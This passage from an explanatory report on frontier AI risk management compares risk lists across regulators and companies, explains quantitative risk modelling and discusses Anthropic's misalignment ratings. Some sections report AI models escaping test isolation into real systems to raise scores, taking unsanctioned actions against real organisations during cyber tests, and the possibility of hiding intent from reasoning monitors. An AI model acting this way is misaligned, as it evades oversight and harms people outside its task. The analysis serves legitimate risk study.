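The hospital attack shows how much the wording matters. The Code's cyber entry covers "enabling" large-scale attacks, including by making them easier for malicious people to carry out, so the entry applies regardless of who directed the model.

Discrimination is a harder case. Suppose thousands of employers use one model to screen job applications, and it marks down older applicants. A company following the Code has to consider this risk, because the Code lists discrimination among its examples and "discriminatory bias" among its sources of risk. But the company could then drop the risk at step 3 by arguing that much weaker models show the same bias, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. An opponent could reply that only the most capable models are good enough for so many employers to rely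 on. The Code doesn't settle this. The question would not come up under the two American laws, because the bias causes no deaths or property loss.

The four specified risks have had more visible influence than the open-ended search. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes only those four categories. OpenAI may have run the whole procedure and found nothing to add, but a company could also stop at the four required risks. The list can change, because the European Commission's AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years.

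### China's wider classification

China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The framework, published by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, is guidance for developers, service providers and users. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses.

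TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by where they arise. *Inherent* risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities, and include made-up answers, discrimination and poisoned training data. *Application* risks come from using AI, and include cyberattacks, agents that exceed their permissions and robots that injure people. *Secondary* risks are effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

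Despite its breadth, the framework still covers severe risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in the 2025 version about abuse of open-source models and loss of control. That version also named the spread of nuclear and biochemical weapon knowledge, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The 2026 version describes models that broke out of isolated tests and into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 included this risk in its classification within two months of the disclosures in July.

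Some risks make more sense on a government's list than on a company's. For example, TC260 lists foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk because they can interrupt supply. Such controls are a risk to the AI industry, and a developer elsewhere would have little reason to list them.

### The lists compared

| Risk area | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic | California and New York | European Commission's Code | TC260 |
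|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, with two thresholds | Yes, for expert-level help | Specified | Named in version 2.0 |
| Cyberattack | Yes | At least indirectly, under automated research | Yes, if the model acts without human oversight or evades control | Specified | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, as autonomous behaviour | Yes, as misaligned AI | Yes, as evading control | Specified | Yes |
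| Automated AI research | Yes, as autonomous behaviour | Yes | Not by itself | Part of loss of control | Preface warns of self-improving AI |
| Manipulation | Not a consensus domain | Left to other policies | Only theft or extortion without human oversight | Specified | Yes, for emotional manipulation by robots |
| Discrimination | No | Left to other policies | No | Must be considered | Yes |
| Job loss | No | Left to other policies | No | Not named; "economic security" is closest | At least broadly, as an effect on social structure |

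The entries for the American laws assume that the harm also reaches the legal minimum.

Automated AI research is hard to fit into definitions based on deaths and damage, because faster research doesn't directly injure anyone. Anthropic includes it because it could make every other threat on the list develop very quickly. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect that California will have to respond to this problem. The state's definition of catastrophic risk covers it only through the incidents that might follow.

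The Frontier Model Forum argues that countries generally acknowledge the extreme risks, but that culture may shape how people see other kinds. The top three rows support the first claim. The discrimination row is a reason to doubt the second, because the EU and China both include discrimination despite having very different political systems.

### The argument for a narrow set

The case for keeping the list short has four premises, and each is open to challenge.

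Some harms are so large that they outweigh the rest even when they are unlikely. If a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Few everyday misuses of a chatbot come close. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, and it compares one enormous event with one small one. Small events add up. The fraudsters in the running example would take $2.4 million a year without safeguards, so 417 such groups would together pass California's $1 billion figure. (Diffuse harms are also harder to measure, which makes them easy to underrate.)

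A second premise is that companies must prevent irreversible harms but can correct other harms after they appear. For example, a company can retrain a biased model, but it has no way to recall a virus. This premise is the best reason for stopping a release over a few risks, but it does not justify leaving every slow harm off the list, because slow harms can also be permanent. An applicant who was wrongly screened out at 55 may never work again, and a small group that gains control of a country's institutions over ten years may be as hard to remove as one that seizes them overnight. The Forum's wording is "instantaneous or potentially irreversible", so a harm does not have to be sudden to qualify. The European Commission's Code treats speed and irreversibility as separate characteristics and requires neither.

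Evaluators' time and executives' attention are also limited. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most systemic risks. One team assessing four risks in turn would therefore need at least 80 business days, and ten risks would take at least 200, most of a working year. A company could hire more teams, but specialists in biological weapons are scarce, and executives who receive 40 risk assessments before a launch may not read any of them properly.

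This premise is a better argument for treating risks unequally than for leaving some off the list. Adding a risk to a register takes very little work. TC260 keeps a long list but assigns grades based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it, then matches the response to the grade. Companies also mostly gather evidence on the risks they have listed, so a risk left out for lack of evidence tends to stay out. Ziosi and colleagues name inequality from biased outputs as one of frontier AI's significant safety risks, alongside cyberattacks, so even specialists in frontier risk don't all accept the short list.

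The remaining premise is that only the developer can test a model for weapons knowledge before release, protect the weights and decide not to deploy. Others can help address a harm such as biased hiring, because an employer can see whom a screening tool rejects and a court can apply discrimination law to the result. Lawmakers have often separated risks in this way. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the New York Assembly, said other important concerns about AI belong in separate legislation. Some of that legislation exists. Fisher Phillips notes that most state AI laws and proposals focus on matters such as bias and discrimination, and ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, mentions others on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

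But if everyone assigns a risk to someone else, no one may take responsibility for it. Suppose 2,000 employers use the same flawed screening model, and each wrongly rejects three applicants a year. Together they wrongly reject 6,000 people a year, yet no employer has enough cases to notice a pattern. Only the developer could find the flaw with a single test and fix it for everybody, which is a reason for it to include the risk. A proposed law doesn't make anyone responsible for the risk either, and one that binds employers may not apply to the developer.

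On balance, the premises justify a short list of risks that can stop a release, but they don't justify managing only those risks. A company can easily overlook this distinction when the framework is the only document that sets thresholds. To avoid this, it can record each risk it leaves out as carefully as each one it includes. For the screening model, the register could state why the framework omits the risk (weaker models have the same bias), who in the company is responsible for it (the head of product policy), how the company checks for it (a quarterly test with matched applications that differ only in age) and when to reconsider the exclusion (if the same flaw appears at several customers).

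The record for job loss would be the hardest to complete. An employer that replaces staff with a model usually breaks no rule, and no test of a single model can show how many jobs will be lost. A company might reasonably decide that governments should own this risk. It would then have to name the government body that has agreed to own it, or leave the owner field blank.

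## Estimating how likely a harm is

After a company identifies a risk, it has to estimate how likely the harm is. Much of the evidence comes from capability tests, such as the share of hacking exercises a model solves or biology questions it answers correctly, but these scores don't give the probability of harm.

Suppose a model persuades 80% of the volunteers in a test to reveal a password. That doesn't tell the company how many criminals would use the model, how many would get past its filter, or whether an accountant at work is as easy to fool as a paid volunteer. If the next model scores 90%, fraud losses might double or might not change at all. (A score can also stop rising because the test has become too easy.)

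To estimate the likelihood of harm from a score, analysts build a *risk model*, a chain of steps from the source of the risk to the harm, with a likelihood or quantity for each step. They choose a specific scenario, split it into steps, and use evidence or expert judgment to estimate each one. They then combine these estimates into an overall result that reflects the uncertainty in each.

### A worked example

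The email fraud in the running example cost each victim about $2,000. In a more ambitious version, criminals impersonate a firm's chief executive and ask someone in the finance department to make an urgent payment. Suppose that they make 1,000 attempts a year, that 1% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $10 million:

1,000 × 1% × $10 million = $100 million a year

The criminals then get a model that can imitate the executive's writing and voice. It saves them time, so they make 1,200 attempts, and 1.5% succeed:

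1,200 × 1.5% × $10 million = $180 million a year

The model adds $80 million a year compared with a world without it. The 1.5% is the hardest number to defend, and splitting it into parts helps.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message reaches someone who can make payments | 50% | 50% | Victims' records |
| That person believes it | 10% | 15% | Staged calls to staff who have agreed to take part |
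| The bank lets the payment through | 20% | 20% | Bank records |
| All three | 1% | 1.5% | The product of the rows above |

Anyone who disagrees with the total can point to the row they dispute. The capability test is relevant only to the second row.

These estimates are still uncertain. The staged calls may have exaggerated the effect. If the share of people who believe the message rises only to 11%, the overall success rate would be 1.1%. Alternatively, the model might also help criminals make the payment look routine. If the bank then lets through 40% of payments instead of 20%, the success rate would be 3%. The added harm could therefore be anywhere from $32 million to $260 million a year. If the company's limit were $100 million, the company could not tell whether the harm exceeded it. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about the share of payments the bank lets through, so the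 company would know to study that next.

The best guess also understates the average harm. If success rates of 1.1%, 1.5% and 3% are equally likely, the average added harm is $124 million, compared with $80 million in the middle case, because the bad case is much further from the middle than the good one. Uncertainty about AI risks is often lopsided in this way, so a company that reports only its best guess will tend to understate the risk.

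A real model has dozens of uncertain inputs. Analysts usually combine them by *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer picks a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can then use the spread of totals to estimate, for example, the chance that losses exceed $200 million. This is more realistic than setting every input to its worst value, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the scenario. If the criminals switch from payments to blackmail, none of the totals will account for the change.

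### Fault trees and event trees

The table above is a simple *event tree*. An event tree starts from an initial event, such as a fraudulent message, and branches wherever events could go one way or another. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the likelihood of its outcome. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having occurred. For the bank, the analyst therefore needs to know how often it lets through payments that a genuine employee has requested in good faith, which may be much higher than its rate for fraudulent payments in general.

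A *fault tree* runs the other way, from the harm back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins alternatives. Suppose a forged phone call would convince 6% of employees and a forged email would convince 4%, and the criminals try both. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.94 × 0.96) = 9.8%

which is close to the 10% in the table.

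Assuming that safeguards fail independently can greatly understate the risk. If two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous requests and fail independently, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. But suppose both rely on the same label to decide which traffic to check, and the label is wrong for one dangerous request in 200, so that neither safeguard checks it. Then at least one in 200 gets past both, 50 times as many. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each quantity's probability depends on the quantities that influence it, can show the shared label explicitly, while a simple tree tends to hide it.

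Trees work best for machinery, because machine parts don't adapt to countermeasures as criminals do. If banks improve their checks, some gangs will give up and others will find a different route, so other branches of the tree change too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, describes only a small body of research on how to model AI-enabled risks.

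### Structured expert elicitation

Where there are no records or experiments, analysts have to ask experts for their judgement. In an ordinary meeting, later answers drift towards the first one or towards the boss's. *Structured expert elicitation* is a set of procedures for reducing this distortion. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss why they differ, and revise them privately. A facilitator then combines the results.

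Discussing experts' estimates can matter more than averaging them. If four experts think that 11% to 15% of employees would believe a forged call and a fifth thinks 30%, discussion can show why. The fifth expert may have misread the question, or may be the only one who has investigated a case.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray et al., 2025) used this approach to estimate risk from test results. In a pilot study, experts following the IDEA protocol were given information from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises on which many companies test their models, and asked to estimate probabilities in a cyberattack scenario. The pilot mainly shows that specialists can use the difficulty of the exercises a model solves to estimate how often an attacker with that model would succeed, and that the steps of their reasoning can be written down.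 It gives no evidence that the probabilities are right, because nobody yet had outcomes to compare them with.

### Quantitative models of cyberattacks and epidemics

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has developed the approach furthest. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps:

1. Define the scenario.
2. Split it into quantities that someone could estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using historical data.
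4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as test scores.
5. Have experts estimate how those indicators change each quantity.
6. Combine the quantities into a statement such as "a 10% chance of more than $500 million in losses this year".

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025), a companion paper, applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Experts then estimate how a model with given scores on Cybench and a second test, BountyBench, would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Barrett and colleagues fit a curve to each set of estimates and run a Monte Carlo simulation. They find that AI increases the risk, but by different mechanisms in different attacks. Knowing the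 mechanism is more useful to a company than knowing only the total risk, because a safeguard that makes attacks less likely to succeed helps little if AI mainly increases the number of attackers.

Consulting human experts is slow and expensive, so Barrett and colleagues also had language models play the part of experts and compared their estimates with those of people. Using language models makes it practical to update a risk model whenever a new AI model comes out. But agreement with humans is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because language models learn from what human experts have written, so both could make the same mistake.

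Another way to connect abilities to attacks is to look for bottlenecks. The SaferAI methodology summarises work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who count a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources needed for an attack. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $2,000 for writing phishing emails. A model that writes the emails for free saves the attacker 2%, however convincing they are, while a model that halves the cost of a $60,000 step saves 30%.

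The best-known forecasts of biological risk come from *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), for which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median specialist estimated a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on proprietary models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

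An increase of 1.2 percentage points, multiplied by 100,000 deaths, is at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, so the forecasts imply that a single test result, and what it represents, matters a great deal. They also suggest that safeguards could remove most of the increase, which is probably more useful to a company deciding what to do.

The specialists' record is some reason to treat their forecasts with caution. Most of them did not expect a model to pass the virology test before 2030, yet OpenAI's o3 model appears to have done so by April 2025. They could underestimate AI progress and still be right about epidemics, but nobody can check a forecast of 0.3% a year in a reasonable time. Even if the true figure were 1.5% a year, the next decade would most likely pass without such an epidemic.

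### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An experiment can measure how much a model would help a beginner in a laboratory, so experts' estimates need not rest on intuition alone. Models were already beating experts on written tests, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) points out that such tests can't measure this help, because they don't cover manual skill or show whether a novice knows what to ask and how to apply the answer.

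In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble part of the process of making a virus. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

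Only about nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect, and its result doesn't show that AI doesn't help. The estimated range includes both a slight hindrance and a more than doubled chance of success. The result does rule out, at least for those models and participants, the dramatic effect one might have predicted from the written tests.

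The models are now well over a year old, which limits the trial more than anything in its design. Anthropic's most recent models are far more capable, and the company says they may give significant help to people trying to make weapons. The trial is still a good reason to be cautious about inferring laboratory success from test scores. But it is out of date as an estimate of what today's models can do, and a repeat with current models would also be out of date by the time it was published.

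### Evidence that people attempt misuse

Every misuse scenario begins with an attempt, and the evidence on attempts comes largely from the companies. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to judge how much more harm each group did with AI than it could have done without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. Anthropic argues that commentators worry too much about AI finding software flaws and too little about the help it gives at every other stage of an attack. If so, a risk model that includes AI assistance at only one step will understate the danger.

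The cases extend beyond cybercrime. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A trial with novices is a poor guide to the risk from scientists.

These reports are strong evidence that some people try to misuse AI models, but they are much less useful for estimating how many, because a company can count only those it catches. If a company bans ten groups, there were 20 in total if its monitoring catches half of them, and 100 if it catches a tenth. The number of bans can also rise either because misuse has increased or because the company has started looking harder.

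Harm that begins with the model itself needs different evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 test runs (21%) by the UK's AI Security Institute. With so few runs, the true rate for that test could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. But the testers had switched off the usual cyber safeguards and told the model to hack something, so multiplying 21% by the number of conversations Claude has in a day would greatly overestimate the number of break-ins. In an event tree, the 21% should come after a branch for how often anyone gives a model such a task in such conditions.

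### Anthropic's estimates in words

For the risk that its own models turn against their developers' intentions, Anthropic has built something close to a risk model and filled it with words. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which covers the period up to 15 July, the risk from misalignment is the total catastrophic harm to expect from it after safeguards. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks this down as

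chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

It considers three kinds of misalignment. *Known* misalignment is behaviour the company has reason to believe exists, such as recklessness in pursuit of a task. Unknown misalignment is either *pervasive*, which would show up in many kinds of situations, or *context-dependent*, which appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. The argument rests on eight claims.

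| Claim | What Anthropic assesses | Its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to act against oversight unnoticed | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Severe, pervasive misalignment exists without Anthropic knowing | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
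| 5 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The list of routes to harm is good enough | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | Low |

Like the table of fraud steps, this structure is helpful because a critic can accept one claim and reject another. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Claim 3 but rejects Claim 6, arguing that if pervasive misalignment had gone undetected, Anthropic would be unlikely to have stopped its effects.

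The claims are not independent, though. Anthropic has seen no sign of severe misalignment, but this is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. Most of the other claims therefore depend on Claim 1, as the two safeguards in the example depended on a shared label. Anthropic accepts that many of these claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

Some of the evidence for Claim 1 has weakened. Anthropic relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning to monitor them. If the process that grades a model during training has access to that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic discovered that the grading process had accidentally had access in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz, and it believes that this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor. It had previously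 thought that it had fixed almost all such leaks. The discovery makes "we would have noticed" a less convincing argument, though it doesn't show that the models have covert abilities.

Probabilities expressed in words are also hard to combine. Suppose "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means 60%. The chance that pervasive misalignment exists and safeguards fail to stop it is then 1% × 40%, or 0.4%. If the phrases mean 5% and 50%, which is also a reasonable reading, the chance is 2.5%, about six times as high.

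### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated misalignment risk in words at least four times. The first rating was in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and the second was in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, which called the risk "sabotage".

| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
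| April 2026, for Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Low |

In April, Anthropic believed that the risk had gone up but still described it as "very low", with an added qualification. A reader who saw only those two words each time would have concluded that nothing had changed.

Anthropic attributes the August change to the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but says that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It chose the higher rating anyway because it had become less certain. That is a legitimate reason, since uncertainty can raise the expected harm even if the best guess doesn't change, as in the fraud example. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft against internal documents, and according to the model's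 published review, senior people argued on both sides of the choice.

Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic could not have rated the total risk "very low", even if all its other arguments were perfect. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Numerical estimates would have made this problem obvious.

### A rating revised in retrospect

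The August report also changed a rating that Anthropic had already published. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to keep people from getting help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms through which contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that could have revealed the problem.

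Anthropic then had a model search the messages from the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the others came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a sample of the exercises, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. Even so, it now rates the risk in February as "low" rather than the "very low" it had published.

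Discovering a problem can raise a company's estimate of past risk even if the problem seems to have caused no harm. Anthropic explains that such a discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An example with invented numbers shows why this reasoning is sound. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the safeguards work and 1 in 1,000 if they have a serious hidden gap. A company that thinks there is a 2% chance of such a gap should estimate its risk at about 3 in 100,000. If finding one gap makes it think the chance of another is 20%, its estimate rises about sevenfold, to 21 in 100,000, even though no one was harmed and the model did not change.

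Most of that estimate comes from the chance that the company is wrong about its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. A detailed analysis of what the model knew about biology would not have revealed that omission.

### What the words commit a company to

Such ratings alone commit a company to very little. Mowshowitz notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition, and he would be inclined to say "medium" for misalignment. Without definitions, readers can't tell from the ratings whether he and Anthropic agree about the facts.

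A rating could still matter if a change in it led to action. In February Anthropic concluded from its ratings that its continued development and deployment of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society. By August the misalignment rating had risen from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic reached the same conclusion. Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but it is not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). No public information connects the decision about Model 2 to the higher rating.

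Anthropic could reasonably reply that "low" is still low, and that no sensible policy would halt a company over a one-word change made out of caution. But then the reader needs to know which word would require a halt, and what evidence would lead Anthropic to use it.

Publishing a verbal rating, even an imprecise one, gives outsiders a claim to challenge. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February rating of "very low" for automated research. METR could reach that conclusion without knowing exactly what "very low" means because it could inspect the reasoning behind the rating.

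### False precision or hidden guesses

Many people in the field are wary of putting numbers on such risks. A figure like 0.4% looks like a measurement, even if it comes from multiplying three guesses. People will quote it without its uncertainty range, and executives may treat a drop from 0.4% to 0.3% as an achievement. Using numbers can also lead companies to focus on whatever is easiest to count. And once a company sets a numerical limit, its analysts know which estimates would allow a release, which may bias their work.

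The reply is that verbal estimates rest on guesses too. Someone who writes "very unlikely" either has a range of probabilities in mind or doesn't know what they mean. Leaving out the number prevents anyone from checking whether the judgement fits with the others, as with Claim 8, and doesn't make it more modest. Words are also at least as easy as numbers to adjust under pressure, since a company can keep calling a risk "very low" while it grows several times over.

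Anthropic's own practice supports the reply, because the company has used numbers where it thought it could. Mowshowitz reports that, for novel biological weapons, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group makes a serious attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or it escapes. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such groups.

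The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. For a pandemic that kills 10 million people, that is the difference between 500 and 200,000 expected deaths a decade. The width of the range is useful information that the word "low" would hide, though sceptics could take it as proof that the exercise is pointless. Giving numbers also lets critics make specific objections. Mowshowitz thinks the 5–20% is far too low given the history of laboratory accidents, an objection nobody could have made to the phrase "unlikely but plausible". He also asks how many groups Anthropic has in mind, and whether the chance of success shouldn't depend on how much AI helps.

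The objection about false precision is strong against single figures but fairly weak against ranges. A company that can't confidently choose between 1% and 2% can use bands that each cover a factor of ten or more, as Wisakanto and colleagues propose. "Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year" is imprecise, but it still excludes higher and lower probabilities. If Anthropic had attached a band like this to "very low", readers would know whether the April increase covered a tenth of the band or nearly all of it.

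Giving a probability as a range doesn't ensure that the estimate is honest, and there will never be enough catastrophes to test whether a company's ranges are accurate. But a company can check its forecasts of earlier events in the chain that could lead to a catastrophe. In February, Anthropic could have published its estimate of the chance that it would discover, within six months, that an important safeguard had been off for most of a year. Companies could make similar forecasts of how many staff a cloned voice will fool in the next exercise, or how many new ways around a filter outside testers will find. If a company keeps finding twice as many failures as it predicted, readers have reason to distrust its estimates of catastrophes too.

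## Measuring severity and harms to society

To estimate a risk, a company has to forecast how often a harm will happen and work out how bad it would be. It therefore needs a unit for measuring severity.

### Units of severity

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | People who die | Injury, illness, and how long the victims would otherwise have lived |
| Healthy life-years lost | Years lost to early death, plus years of poor health weighted by how bad they are | Losses that aren't medical, such as a job or a person's privacy |
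| Money | Theft, damage and lost income | Anything without a price |
| People affected | Everyone the harm reaches | How badly it hurts each of them |
| Reversibility | Whether people can undo the harm, how fast and at what cost | The size of the harm |

Deaths are the easiest harm to count, but they miss much of the harm a chatbot could do. Suppose a chatbot leaves 1,000 people depressed for a year. A company that counts only deaths would record no harm. If a year of that depression is 40% as bad as losing a year of healthy life, the harm is 400 healthy life-years, the same as ten deaths among people with 40 healthy years left. The 40% is a value judgement, which researchers usually derive by asking members of the public to compare illnesses.

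Money has a different bias. Losing $2,000 to email fraud is an irritation to one person and half the life savings of another. A limit can also imply a price that nobody states. California's two limits for a catastrophe, 50 victims or $1 billion in property damage, equate one victim with $20 million of property. (The legislators may not have intended an exchange rate.)

The number of people affected is often the only figure available for a harm to society, but it is the least informative measure. "One million people affected" could mean that they received spam or that they lost their homes. Reversibility isn't an amount, so a company has to record it alongside a measure of amount, such as the number of people affected. A bank can refund a stolen payment within a week, but nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again.

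Totals also don't show who is harmed. If a screening tool wrongly rejects 6,000 applicants a year, the total is the same whether those rejected are a cross-section of the public or everyone rejected is over 55.

A company doesn't have to choose a single unit. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management standards allow several values for one risk, so a register can list deaths, money and reversibility side by side. (Ranking unlike harms against each other is a separate problem.)

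### When a few events cause most of the harm

Whatever the unit, an average can mislead. Suppose losses from one kind of AI-assisted cyberattack follow this invented pattern:

| Kind of year | Chance | Losses | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | $10 million | $9.8 million |
| Bad | 1.5% | $1 billion | $15 million |
| Catastrophic | 0.5% | $50 billion | $250 million |

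The average is about $275 million a year, although no single year is close to that figure. The catastrophic years account for 91% of it. Someone with 20 years of records would have a two-in-three chance of seeing only ordinary years, and would then estimate the average at $10 million a year.

Statisticians call such harm *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the largest events are rare but big enough to dominate the total. Wars and epidemics follow this pattern, but road accidents don't. No single crash accounts for a noticeable share of a country's yearly road deaths, so a few years of records give a good estimate of the next year's total.

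Banks and insurers use two measures for this problem, and Ziosi and colleagues mention both. *Value at risk* is the loss that a company will exceed in only a small share of years. In the example, the 99% value at risk is $1 billion. It would still be $1 billion if a catastrophic year cost $500 billion instead of $50 billion, so it can fail to reflect the size of the worst losses. *Conditional value at risk* is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. In the example, half of those years are bad and half are catastrophic, so the average is $25.5 billion.

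Conditional value at risk suits catastrophes better, but it depends on the probability of a catastrophic year, which is the least certain number in the table. If that probability is 1% rather than 0.5%, the conditional value at risk is $50 billion, and 20 years of records are too few to distinguish between the two probabilities.

### Small effects on many people

Harms to society are even harder to measure because they build up slowly, have several causes, and often consist of small effects on many people. People also disagree about whether they are harms.

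The best-known figures on small effects come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated what share of users show signs of mental distress in a given week. In *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, the Australian Psychological Society multiplied two of these rates by the roughly 800 million users ChatGPT had at the time. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

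| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the rates haven't changed since October 2025. OpenAI's next major update on the subject, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reported safer responses in difficult test conversations but gave no new rates. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The user total may also count some people more than once, because OpenAI's researchers have counted accounts and browser cookies, and one person can have several of each.

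Detection errors can also distort the measured rate. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of rare cases. Suppose that 500 in every million users really have symptoms of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 400 people correctly and about 300 wrongly, for a total of about 700 in a million, or 0.07%. That matches OpenAI's published rate, even though the true rate in this example is 0.05%.

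Even perfect figures would measure only the *prevalence* of distress (the share of users who have it), not the harm that ChatGPT causes, because many of these people would be in distress without it. Suppose that 2% of the 1.8 million people with signs of suicidal intent, or 36,000, would end up in hospital if ChatGPT didn't exist. The published figure would be 1.8 million whether talking to ChatGPT raised that share to 2.1%, putting 1,800 more people in hospital, or lowered it to 1.9%, keeping 1,800 out.

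To tell these cases apart, someone has to compare similar people with and without the product, and small effects need enormous comparisons. Suppose a chatbot raises the yearly rate of some serious harm from 1.00% to 1.01%. Among a billion users, that is 100,000 more victims. Researchers usually design a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

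2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.0001² = 15.5 million

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%, the 0.01 × 0.99 reflects how much the outcome varies between people, and the 0.0001 is the effect. Because the formula squares the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes a trial four times the size.

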